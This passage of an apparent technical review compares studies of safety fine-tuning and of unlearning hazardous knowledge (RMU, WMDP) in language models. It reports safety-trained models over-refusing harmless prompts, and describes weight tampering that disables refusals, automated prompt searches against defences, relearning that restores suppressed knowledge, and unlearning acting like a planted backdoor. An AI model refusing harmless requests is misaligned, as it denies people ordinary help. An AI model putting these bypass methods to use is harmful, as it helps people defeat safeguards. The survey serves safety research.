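Xue and Mirzasoleiman also prove a theorem about a much simpler model, in which a single matrix turns inputs into outputs. It starts with a perfect solution to a base task, which stands for reasoning, and training then fits it to a new task, which stands for safety. If the LoRA rank r is at least r_new, the rank that the new task needs, then

base-task loss ≤ C · (r − r_new) / d_base + a negligible term.

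C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, so a loss of C means that the base task has gone entirely. The intrinsic dimension d_base is the stable rank of the matrix that solves the base task. The proof assumes that training reaches the best possible solution of the given rank, along with three conditions on the data:

- The inputs that matter for the two tasks lie in directions at right angles to each other.
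- Each task's inputs also contain some noise in all other directions, but it is much weaker than the other task's signal.
- The new task's signal is strong enough relative to its noise. Specifically, this ratio exceeds the base task's largest singular value divided by the new task's smallest nonzero one.

Noise in the new task's data causes forgetting. In that data, the base task's directions contain only noise, so any weights that respond to them add error. Full training removes that error by setting those weights to zero, which erases the base task and raises its loss to at least C. LoRA has too little rank to do this in every direction. It first uses its rank to learn the new task, because that reduces the error most, and any rank left over erases the base task's strongest directions.

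Suppose the base task uses 100 equally strong directions and the new task needs one. A rank-1 LoRA update then erases none of the base task. A rank-5 update has four spare directions, which raise the base-task loss to 4% of C. If the base task used only two directions, one spare direction would erase half of it. In simulations, no rank worked for both tasks when the intrinsic dimension was 1.2, a few ranks did at 15.5, and a wide range did at 118.5.

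The theorem shows how excess rank can do harm, but it applies only loosely to real reasoning models. Safety training normally stops after a few passes, long before it would erase everything the safety data don't use. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that reasoning has a high intrinsic dimension because it is complex, but they don't measure that dimension. The right-angle assumption also excludes the case that should worry developers most, in which safety and reasoning depend on the same directions.

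They predicted that LoRA would protect simple instruction following less than reasoning, because instruction following should have a lower intrinsic dimension. They tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, and LoRA failed to give a good trade-off between safety and scores on three language-understanding tests. But the model was also much smaller than the others and was given different tests, and either difference could explain the failure. Results from the chat models that Mou and colleagues trained count against the intrinsic-dimension explanation. LoRA lowered the MMLU scores of Llama and Qwen by about one point, and Mistral's by about three and a half.

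### Are the training answers to blame?

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that changing the answers in the safety data makes a large difference to the loss even when all the weights are trained, which suggests that excess rank does not cause all of it. Before training, they asked the model to rewrite the reasoning and answer in each safety example in its own words. They kept the original text where the rewrite ran too long or commented on the task. They then trained every weight of s1.1-7B separately on the original and rewritten data, with the same settings.

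| Training data | Safe responses | Reasoning average | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 57.8% | 81.4% |
| DirectRefusal | 99.5% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| DirectRefusal, reworded | 96.3% | 48.7% | 65.6% |

Rewording recovered more than three quarters of the lost reasoning performance but lowered safety by 3 points. In a further experiment with 600 examples, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of reworded examples increased from 0% to 100%.

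Xie and colleagues conclude that training answers do harm when they differ from what the model would write itself. But rewording the answers also replaced one fixed sentence with many different ones, which may have made it harder for the model to learn to start every answer with that sentence. Results from the other two datasets they tried suggest that this matters. Rewording raised the reasoning average by 21 points for R1-ACT, whose working follows a fixed three-step pattern, but by only 3 points for STAR-1, whose working is more varied.

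In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) test more cleanly whether the source of the answers matters. They trained every model with LoRA, at rank 32 on the query and value matrices. To get safety examples, they told a model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, recorded its reasoning and refusal, and left the instruction out during training. They added the model's normal answers to harmless requests and removed anything that a safety classifier rejected. This keeps the training answers close to the model's own outputs, which the experiments on KL divergence linked to low forgetting.

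Training Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers made it much safer and barely changed its reasoning average, which went from 64.9% to 64.4%. Training it on answers from a DeepSeek model of similar size lowered the average by 22.6 points. The DeepSeek model was the weaker reasoner, averaging 53.8%, but Qwen ended up well below that, so copying poorer reasoning can't fully explain the drop. LoRA did not prevent this loss. Mou and colleagues likewise found that LoRA training on code or finance data reduced general ability more than LoRA training on safety data.

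Lee and colleagues also trained models on DirectRefusal with LoRA and tested them on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Qwen3-0.6B refused 84% of these prompts, up from 5%, and Qwen3-8B refused 38%, up from almost none. The refusal rate of the 8B DeepSeek model, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman also used, rose from 0.4% to 50%, and its reasoning average fell by nearly 5 points. The rank-one results may therefore look better than they are, because tests of harmful requests, mathematics, science and code do not measure refusals of harmless everyday requests.

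Both the type of update and the answers in the training data evidently matter. Xie and colleagues also combined the two remedies, using a 4-bit form of LoRA at rank 16 on reworded data, and reported 98.7% safe responses with no loss of reasoning. The matching run on the original DirectRefusal data is harder to interpret. Its three safety scores and two of its four reasoning scores were identical to the untrained model's, so the update apparently did almost nothing.

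### Reinforcement learning for safety

Huang and colleagues used only SFT and did not know whether RL would also weaken reasoning. In one comparison by Lee and colleagues on Qwen3-0.6B, RL using GRPO with a safety reward raised the reasoning average slightly, from 45.0% to 45.7%. But it improved safety less than training on the model's own filtered answers, and took 21 hours rather than three.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used RL on DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, after a short SFT stage on 100 prompts. The RL stage rewarded safe reasoning, safe answers, consistency between the two, and useful advice. The training also included mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks.

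At each step, their method compares the safety gradient g_s with the reasoning gradient g_r, the changes that each objective calls for. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

g̃_s = g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r.

For example, if the reasoning gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−3, 4), the correction changes the safety gradient to (0, 4). The corrected update no longer reduces reasoning performance, at least for very small steps and for the kinds of reasoning in the training mix.

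The table shows averages over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 65.5% | 73.4% |
| GRPO with a single safety reward | 44.2% | 61.8% | 72.5% |
| PPO with a single safety reward | 44.1% | 62.1% | 72.2% |
| *SAVeR²* | 47.4% | 64.8% | 73.8% |

Even plain RL lowered scores by less than 4 points, a much smaller drop than SFT on DirectRefusal caused in s1.1. The full method lowered the 671B model's MMLU score by 1.3 points. In the ablation, removing either the reasoning data or the gradient correction lowered the MATH-500 score from 93.1% to 90.6%, so each contributed modestly.

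Over-refusal remained a problem. The model trained without harmless examples wrongly refused 48% of the prompts in three over-refusal tests. Adding harmless examples lowered this to 22%, still above the original DeepSeek model's 5%. This problem did not show up in the mathematics and coding scores either, which were good.

### Narrow safety updates are fragile

A safety update that barely changes the rest of the model may be easy to undo. Researchers have repeatedly found that the safety behaviour of released models depends on a small part of the network, so someone with access to the weights can disable it and keep most other abilities. Training all the weights does not seem to prevent this, since models that went through their developers' ordinary post-training have the same weakness. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks, and their results don't show whether rank-one safety training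 is even more fragile.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tried to spread safety behaviour across more of the model. During preference training, they gradually switched off the neurons on which refusals depended most, so that the rest of the model had to learn to refuse without them. At the end they switched the neurons back on. They trained all layers except the first and last, in four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained those layers too, the model refused more harmless prompts and lost slightly more ability.

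They then tampered with the trained models in ways that the training had not targeted, and scored the answers from 0 (a refusal or nothing useful) to 1 (fully harmful). The average score fell from 0.79 to 0.04 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 0.68 to 0.33 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the least improved model. A control on Gemma-2-2B suggests that switching off the right neurons was essential. Under the kind of tampering that the method was designed to resist, the original model scored 0.71. Preference training alone reduced this to 0.52, switching off random neurons to 0.50, and the full method to 0.23.

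MMLU scores changed by only −3.2 to +0.7 points, and the models refused only 1% to 4% of harmless prompts. These results look somewhat better than they should, because 150 training examples came from the same collection as the harmless test prompts, and none of the capability tests focused on mathematics or programming. The researchers also did not consider attackers who retrain the model. Even so, changing nearly every layer caused far smaller losses than DirectRefusal did, perhaps because half of the 2,000 training examples were harmless requests.

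## Unlearning hazardous knowledge by updating three layers

A model that refuses dangerous requests usually still has the knowledge to answer them, so anyone who gets past the refusals can obtain it. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), one of the most widely used methods for removing such knowledge, changes weights in only three neighbouring layers. The first tests suggested that this barely reduced the model's other capabilities, but later tests found that the model did worse on ordinary questions containing a term from the hazardous texts.

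### The WMDP questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU and a test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The published test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge or is closely related to it, and removed anything too sensitive to publish. A low score suggests that a model lacks the background knowledge for building a weapon, but scoring well does not prove that it could help to build one.

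The experts also withheld 122 biology questions because of their content. Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous ones. Li and colleagues applied unlearning only to biology and cybersecurity because they were less sure that removing chemistry knowledge would justify the loss of general ability.

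### How RMU works

The forget data are the biology papers that the experts used to write the WMDP questions, along with passages about offensive security from GitHub. The retain data are Wikipedia articles. The training does not use the questions themselves.

Before training starts, a program draws a random vector u of length 1 and keeps it fixed. The researchers also choose a target layer, which for Zephyr-7B is layer 7, counting from 0. Let h(t) be the activation that leaves this layer for token t, and h₀(t) the activation at the same point in a frozen copy of the original model. The two losses are

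F = average over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²,

R = average over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²,

and the optimiser minimises F + α·R. The forget loss F pulls every token of a hazardous text towards the same point, c·u. The retain loss R holds the activations on Wikipedia text where they were. Neither loss refers to the model's output probabilities.

For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200. If the activations on forget data started at zero, F would be 6.5², or about 42. An average shift of only 0.19 on the retain tokens would add about as much to the loss, since 1,200 × 0.19² is about 43. The optimiser can therefore change the activations on hazardous text a lot but must keep those on Wikipedia text almost the same.

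RMU trains for at most 500 steps and updates only layers 5, 6 and 7, the last of which is the target layer. Layers 0 to 4 produce the same activations as before. Layers 8 to 31 also keep their weights, but on hazardous text they now receive activations unlike any they received during the model's original training. Steering can produce a similar shift, but RMU does so by changing the weights.

Li and colleagues trained only the MLPs in the three layers, reasoning that MLPs encode knowledge. Zephyr's layers have the same dimensions as Llama-3-8B's, but its vocabulary is smaller, so it has fewer weights in total, 7.24 billion. The three MLP projections in each of the three layers add up to 528,482,304 weights, or 7.3% of the model. The paper does not make clear whether all three projections were trained. If only one per layer was, the share would be 2.4%. RMU does not use LoRA, so the number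 of trained parameters equals the number of weights that can change.

An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding of the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the benefit came from making the activations larger, regardless of direction, and switched to a random vector. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes the result as collapsing the forget texts to a single point. Questions about two different viruses then produce nearly the same vector, so the later layers have little information with which to distinguish them.

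In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) confirmed that the model also becomes less confident after RMU, giving lower scores to its most likely next tokens on WMDP questions. Its answers to hazardous questions can be gibberish, which there is no reason to expect from a model trained from scratch without the forget data. RMU therefore falls short of the strict ideal of unlearning even when accuracy on the forgotten topics is right.

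### The original results

In 2024, the researchers compared RMU with three older unlearning methods. They used MMLU and MT-Bench, a conversation test in which GPT-4 grades answers on a scale that starts at 1.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% | 1.00 |
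| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 43.8% | 39.3% | 51.2% | 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 40.7% | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8% | 52.0% | 68.2% | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 34.0% | 30.8% | 67.1% | 8.17 |

RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge to near chance and lowered its MMLU score by one point. The older methods removed less of this knowledge and did more damage to the model's other capabilities. After LLMU, the model scored 44.7% on MMLU but received the lowest possible grade for conversation, another case in which a model could still answer many multiple-choice questions after it had stopped writing fluently.

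The MMLU average also hides losses in subjects close to the forget data. Zephyr's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology, which is chance level, and from 65% to 45% in computer security. Its scores fell by 5 points in college biology and 1 point in college computer science. If every subject counts equally, virology and computer security alone lower the average by 0.8 points, so they could account for almost all of the small overall loss. On the chemistry questions, which RMU did not target, Zephyr scored 45.8% both before and after RMU.

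Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers and programming texts as retain data to protect knowledge such as virology, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia, because the model relearns the forgotten content when the retain data are too close to the forget data. Dang, Pham and colleagues tried these closer texts with their own version of RMU on 29 different target layers of Zephyr-7B. For 26 of the layers, the biology score stayed within 2 points of the original. For the other three it fell further, but MMLU also fell, to between 29% and 38%. RMU works by separating one kind of text from another, which is hard here because the two sets of biology texts share much of their vocabulary.

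### Dependence on the targeted layer

Dang, Pham and colleagues found that RMU with c fixed at 6.5 worked on Zephyr-7B when they targeted layers 3 to 10, but not when they targeted later layers. Activations grow as layers add to the residual stream. In the early layers they are shorter than 6.5, and training lengthens them towards the target. From about layer 11 they are already longer than 6.5, and their length hardly changed in the experiments. Training would have to shrink them to reach the target, which may be difficult because the three updated layers would have to cancel what all the earlier layers had added.

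Adaptive RMU, the version that Dang, Pham and colleagues developed, replaces the fixed c with a multiple of each text's original activation length:

c = β · ‖h₀‖, with β = 5.

An activation of length 2 then gets a target of length 10, and one of length 20 gets a target of length 100. This made unlearning possible at most layers. With layer 7 as the target, Zephyr's biology score fell to 23.7% and its MMLU score to 55.0%. With ordinary RMU in the same experiments, they fell to 28.8% and 56.8%.

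The researchers then moved the target in three other models. Each table cell gives the WMDP biology score, then the MMLU score.

| Target layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 64.8% / 60.0% | 71.2% / 62.0% | 67.3% / 58.7% |
| 3 | 65.0% / 60.1% | 46.4% / 60.7% | 28.0% / 54.5% |
| 7 | 26.1% / 56.5% | 29.3% / 60.0% | 26.3% / 55.7% |
| 8 | 63.3% / 59.9% | 33.7% / 60.1% | 24.5% / 47.3% |
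| 11 | 27.4% / 48.1% | 64.9% / 61.3% | 27.6% / 35.1% |
| 12 | 27.1% / 49.3% | 62.8% / 61.5% | 31.4% / 54.5% |
| 17 | 30.3% / 45.4% | 35.5% / 61.3% | 27.4% / 56.7% |
| 25 | 39.2% / 59.4% | 69.6% / 61.9% | 57.5% / 58.6% |
| 31 | 64.8% / 60.1% | 70.4% / 62.1% | 66.0% / 58.2% |

Every run updated three layers, and the layers within each model are the same size, so the number of layers or weights updated can't explain the differences between runs on the same model. Mistral-7B lost 23.6 points on MMLU when the target was layer 11 but only 4.2 when it was layer 12, though both runs removed most of the hazardous biology knowledge and shared two of their three trained layers. In Yi-6B, moving the target from layer 7 to layer 8 made the unlearning fail almost completely.

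No layer was the best target for all the models. Targeting layer 17 gave one of the best results for Mistral-7B but degraded Yi-6B more than targeting any other layer. Llama-3-8B never scored below 59.6% on MMLU, whichever layer was targeted. The high MMLU scores in the last rows don't indicate successful unlearning, because the hazardous knowledge also survived. Late targets may have failed partly because the models were trained too little. Each run had 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, so a weight could move by at most about 0.025, while the required push was largest in the late layers. The tables give one result per layer, so some of the jumps between neighbouring layers could also be due to chance.

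Dang, Pham and colleagues found that, with the target layer fixed at 7, a larger push (a higher c) removed more hazardous knowledge but also lowered MMLU scores considerably.

The damage also depends on what knowledge the developer removes. Dang, Pham and colleagues used Adaptive RMU on Zephyr-7B with textbooks on economics, law and physics as the forget data. Targeting layer 7 brought accuracy on all three subjects close to chance, but average accuracy on the rest of MMLU fell from 58.9% to 39.4%. Removing virology and hacking knowledge with the same target layer had lowered general accuracy by 3 points. The drop was probably larger this time because textbook prose has more in common with ordinary questions than specialist papers do.

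### The damage from one changed answer

MMLU questions rarely mention the terms that fill the forget data, so the standard test does not show how the model handles a question that contains one. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks, by replacing one randomly chosen wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the biology papers. They left out questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been correct.

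The RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored about 28 percentage points lower on the altered questions than on the standard ones, falling to nearly chance. In college biology the drop was close to 30 points. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because an out-of-place option is easy to rule out, so the unlearning must have caused the drop. Thaker and colleagues also tested a version of RMU with extra training to make the forgetting harder to reverse, and it scored below chance in every category they reported.

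An update to three layers can do this because every token passes through those layers. Restricting the update limits where the weights change, but not which texts the change affects. That depends on which inputs the new weights respond to, as with the rank-one safety updates.

The forget loss covers every token in a hazardous text, including "the" and the full stops. To lower it, the model has to treat these common tokens differently in a virology paper than in a Wikipedia article, and it can distinguish them only by what attention has carried over from earlier words. The easiest clue to use is probably the presence of a term characteristic of hazardous texts. Such a term seldom appears in the middle of an unrelated question in Wikipedia text, so the retain loss hardly penalises the model for relying on it.

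*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) found that RMU models are very sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, the activations of all later tokens are distorted. In a multiple-choice question, these include the last token, where the model chooses between A, B, C and D. Even if the correct option's own activations are intact because a hazardous term is inserted after it, the model will still choose badly.

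In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compare the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model by poisoning its training data. During unlearning, the developer plants one by accident. The forget data serve as the poisoned examples, their typical terms as the triggers, and the random vector as the response. The researchers also found the weakness in methods based on preference training, so RMU's choice of three layers can't be the only cause.

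Their analysis treats a stray forget term as a small random shift in the activation, with variance η in every direction. To a first approximation, the resulting change in the output then has the covariance

η · JᵀJ,

where J describes how strongly the output responds to each direction of the activation. A small shift can do great harm if the later layers amplify it. Their remedy is to add a little random noise to the activations on retain data during training, so that the model learns to give the same output despite small shifts. They report that this made the unlearned models much more robust without weakening the forgetting or the retained abilities. It does require the developer to anticipate the problem, since nothing in the standard scores would have revealed it.

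### RMU on newer models

Most of these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried RMU and Adaptive RMU on four models, including the more recent Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo3-7B. They combined forgetting and retention into one score,

score = (1 − w) · m,

where w and m are the WMDP and MMLU accuracies, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. By this formula, with the average of biology and cybersecurity as the WMDP accuracy, the original RMU experiment raised Zephyr-7B from 0.27 to 0.40. Perfect forgetting with no loss on MMLU would have given 0.44.

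| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

RMU made a clear difference only on Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B. The new method in the last column compares the directions of activations, ignoring their lengths, and adjusts α during training. It did best on three models but ruined the fourth. A score of zero means MMLU fell to about the level of guessing.

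Adaptive RMU also scored zero on Mistral-7B, although Dang, Pham and colleagues had kept MMLU at 55.7% with the same method on a model of the same name. The settings must therefore matter a great deal. Atil and colleagues found that the best α varied substantially between models and datasets, and the original experiments had needed a c of 6.5 for Zephyr-7B but 300 for Yi-34B and Mixtral. The poor results on Qwen and Olmo may reflect unsuitable settings more than any resistance in the newer models. Settings that worked on one model can still have no effect on a developer's next model, or can destroy it.

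RMU remains a standard point of comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that improves on RMU, with lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores. These results are for Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B, so they don't show how well either method would work on a current model.

### Return of suppressed knowledge

Li and colleagues suspected from the start that a change to three layers might hide knowledge more than remove it. Some of their tests suggested the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations barely beat chance on the WMDP questions. An automated search for prompts that would break the model's defences also failed after 2,500 steps, though it had succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50. Dang, Pham and colleagues attribute the failed search to the constant activations. The search estimates how each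 change to the prompt would affect the answer, and when the activations stay near c·u whatever the prompt, those estimates carry almost no information. The search's failure is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

However, when Li and colleagues applied the method to Mistral-7B and then trained the model on the cybersecurity texts again, its score recovered. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis of the model's internals, helps explain this. It found that RMU mainly fills the residual stream with "junk" when a text looks hazardous. Removing the junk restored most of the model's coherence and a significant proportion of the hazardous knowledge, but a deeper part of the effect remained.

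Earlier studies found that training a model on some of the forgotten facts also brings back others. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that unlearning builds a single inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses all the forgotten content, and that a little further training disables it. They saw this pattern in a simple classifier with 145 weights, which they had made to forget two groups of points. Retraining it on the second group raised its accuracy on the first from 2% to 93%.

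The proposed remedy is to unlearn in stages. With two groups of data to forget, A and B, the first stage removes A while preserving B, and the second removes both. This should create one inhibitor for A alone and another that also covers B. After staged unlearning, relearning B raised the classifier's accuracy on A to only 30%. With RMU on Zephyr-7B and three groups of WMDP questions, staging also made recovery harder, but mainly in one direction, since relearning the first group still brought back much of the other two. Training on ordinary text about the subject overcame more of the protection than training on questions did.

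A company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning as the last step before release, which is the situation RMU was designed for. Once the weights are public, anyone can continue training the model, so a developer who publishes them has a reason to go beyond a small update that leaves most of the stored knowledge in place. The developer could change more layers, train for longer or repeat the process in stages.

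Each of these gives the optimiser more opportunity to damage other abilities. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, concluded that some apparent successes came from removing too much and others from removing too little. To compare methods fairly, they blended the weights from before and after unlearning until each model had recovered its performance on other data, then measured how much it had forgotten. Blending in equal parts halves the norm of the update and leaves the set of changed weights the same. Some gradient-ascent methods that had seemed excellent at forgetting lost their lead over NPO under this test, because much of their forgetting had come with damage to the model's other abilities.

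## Unlearning with one layer, several layers or all of them

If RMU leaves too much of the targeted knowledge in the model, a developer could let the optimiser change more than three layers. This might remove more of that knowledge, but it might also do more harm to the model's other capabilities.

Studies of unlearning at different layers use the word "layer" in two senses. It can refer to the layers whose weights the optimiser may change, or to the point in the model from which the loss is computed, which is either an internal activation or the final output. RMU computes its loss from the activation that leaves layer 7 and changes weights in layers 5 to 7. Gradient ascent computes its loss from the output probabilities and can change weights in any layer.

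### From one layer to twelve

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) kept the loss the same and varied which layers were updated. It used Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, and TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented facts for testing unlearning. Training raises the model's loss on the forget answers, pushes its output probabilities on forget prompts away from the original model's, and lowers its loss on the retain answers.

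To choose layers, they compute the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss for each layer and compare their lengths:

score = ‖g_forget‖ / (‖g_retain‖ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A small change to a high-scoring layer can affect the forget loss a lot but the retain loss only a little. The score ignores the directions of the gradients, so it penalises a layer with a long retain gradient even if the two are at right angles and don't conflict.

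| Layers updated | Position | Verbatim memory | Knowledge memory | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 5.80 | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Late | 2.35 | 2.50 | 2.85 |
| 2 | Late | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.89 |
| 4 | Middle to late | 1.42 | 1.45 | 2.91 |
| 8 | Mostly middle to late | 1.30 | 1.32 | 2.90 |
| 12 | Early, middle and late | 1.28 | 1.30 | 2.80 |
| 4 | Early only | 4.80 | 4.70 | 2.05 |

All three scores use ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference text's wording appears in the model's output. For verbatim memory, the model continues a forget text from its beginning. For knowledge memory, it answers questions about the forget data, and for utility, it answers questions about the retain data. Scores run from 0 to 10, so a utility of 2.90 means 29% overlap. None of the scores covers mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

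Updating one layer reduced verbatim memory about three quarters as much as updating twelve. Utility barely changed between one and eight layers, and these differences could be noise, since utility varied by about 0.03 between repeated runs in the main experiments. With twelve layers, utility fell by 0.10, but that run also included more early layers, so the drop could come from the number of layers or their position. Position had a larger effect than number. Updating four early layers lowered utility by 29% of its original value and left most of the forget content in place, while updating four later layers removed far more of that content with no measurable loss of utility.

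Small differences from 2.90 also deserve little weight because the paper reports exactly the same scores for the original model on all four datasets, although these include news articles, books and invented facts. Separate measurements are unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so some of these baselines are probably not independent. Training with the retain loss alone raised the utility score to 4.62, so a score that stays at 2.90 could hide damage that training on the retain data offset.

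The method also trained fewer parameters than the layer counts suggest. For Llama-2-7B, the paper lists 7 million trained parameters, but a single attention matrix in that model has 16.8 million weights, so the method must have trained only part of a matrix, or small added matrices like LoRA's.

### Comparisons with updating every layer

No run in the layer comparison updated all 16 layers. The nearest evidence comes from applying older unlearning losses to the whole model and then to selected layers. Each cell gives verbatim memory, then utility.

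| Loss | Whole model | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 4.24 / 2.07 | 2.96 / 2.42 |
| NPO | 2.06 / 2.36 | 1.58 / 2.34 |
| KL-based loss | 4.04 / 1.98 | 2.62 / 2.36 |
| Three-part loss | Not tested | 1.24 / 2.90 |

Selecting layers improved forgetting with all three older losses. It also improved utility with two of them and left it unchanged with the third, NPO. The selected layers reached a utility of 2.90 only with the three-part loss, so much of the method's success must come from the choice of loss.

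Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, compared unlearning in all layers with unlearning in only a few. They were competing in a contest whose organisers had trained OLMo-7B to memorise invented documents, personal details and some real texts. They chose the layers using causal tracing, which adds noise to a name in a question and then restores the original activations one layer at a time. Restoring the activations in layers 0 to 5 brought back the correct answers, so they tried unlearning in those layers.

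Their loss lowers the probability of forget answers and raises that of retain answers. The retain part has a weight α, which they recalculated after each pass through the data:

α = 0.3 · 6^ΔL + 0.8, within fixed limits,

where ΔL is the rise in the retain loss since the start. Without a rise, α is about 1.1; after a rise of 1, it is about 2.6. The table shows the results after eight passes.

| Weights trained | Forget texts reproduced | Forget questions answered | Retain texts reproduced | Retain questions answered | MMLU |
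|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0% | 0% | 74.3% | 34.1% | 39.1% |
| Layers 0–5, attention and MLP | 23.7% | 14.7% | 89.6% | 94.6% | 41.0% |
| Layers 0–5, MLP only | 46.7% | 29.2% | 95.2% | 83.9% | 47.7% |
| Layers 0–5, attention only | 54.2% | 61.4% | 94.6% | 95.8% | 47.2% |

The original model scored 50.9% on MMLU. Training every layer removed all the forget content, but the model answered only about a third of the retain questions. Training the attention and MLP matrices of six layers preserved nearly all the retain answers but did little to protect general knowledge, as MMLU still fell by almost 10 points. Training only the MLP matrices lowered MMLU by just 3 points but left much more of the forget content. The comparison would be fairer if each run stopped at the same level of forgetting.

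In principle, updating more layers need not do more harm, because any update to four layers is also a possible update to all 16 that leaves the other 12 unchanged. Ranjan and colleagues use this to prove that, for one small training step, adding layers can't reduce the most forgetting achievable within a fixed limit on harm to the retain data.

In practice, the optimiser may not find the best update, and the loss can't penalise damage to abilities the retain data doesn't cover. Freezing layers prevents some of this damage, even if the developer doesn't know which abilities are at risk. But it can't prevent damage from changes to the layers still being trained, as the drop in OLMo-7B's MMLU score shows.

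### Toxic language needs several layers

Toxicity is a tendency to write abusive text, not a set of facts, and removing it seems to take more than one or two layers. Atil and colleagues first tried a loss like RMU's, which reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%. They then trained a simple classifier at each of several layers to recognise toxic text from the activation at its last token. The classifier's weights give a direction d_i for layer i, and the new forget loss is

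F = average over toxic texts of Σ_i (h_i · d_i)²,

where h_i is the layer's activation at the last token. The loss reaches zero when every h_i is at right angles to its d_i. On the four models they tested, this reduced toxicity by 6% to 24%.

These experiments updated nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model. In tests of other combinations on Llama-3.1-8B, updating one or two layers left toxicity close to its original level. Updating three or more reduced toxicity more on average, though adding a layer didn't always help. The choice of layers mattered nearly as much as their number, and the most effective groups included middle and late layers.

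The classifiers' toxic directions differed between layers, which may explain why a single layer wasn't enough. Directions from different layers usually had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction, so suppressing one could leave much of the signal intact in other layers.

Summing the loss over layers may exaggerate the benefit of updating more of them. Each layer adds a term, so updating nine layers also puts more weight on forgetting. Atil and colleagues don't report a control that increases the weight of the one-layer loss to match.

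The layer comparison comes from Llama, the model on which the method worked best. On the toxicity version of the combined score, Llama improved from 0.34 to 0.43, while the other three models gained only 0.02 or 0.03.

### Why the best location differs

Early, middle and late layers have each given the best result in some experiment.

| Study | Content to remove | Where the loss reads the model | Best location | Alternatives |
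|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (RMU) | Hazardous knowledge | Layer 7 | Layers 5–7 of 32 | Chosen by search |
| Agrawal and Huang | Invented documents, personal details | Output | Layers 0–5 of 32 | All layers |
| Ranjan and colleagues | Invented facts | Output | Middle to late | Early layers |
| Atil and colleagues | Toxic language | Each chosen layer | Middle to late | Many combinations |

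The type of content does not explain the whole pattern. Agrawal and Huang removed invented facts, as did Ranjan and colleagues, yet one study favours early layers and the other finds them the worst choice. Both studies also use a loss that makes the forget answers less likely and the retain answers more likely, although Ranjan and colleagues add a third term.

Both studies tested their models with questions about the retain data, so differences between the tests don't explain the different results either. After their early layers were trained, OLMo-7B still answered 94.6% of the questions, while Llama-3.2-1B lost 29% of its utility.

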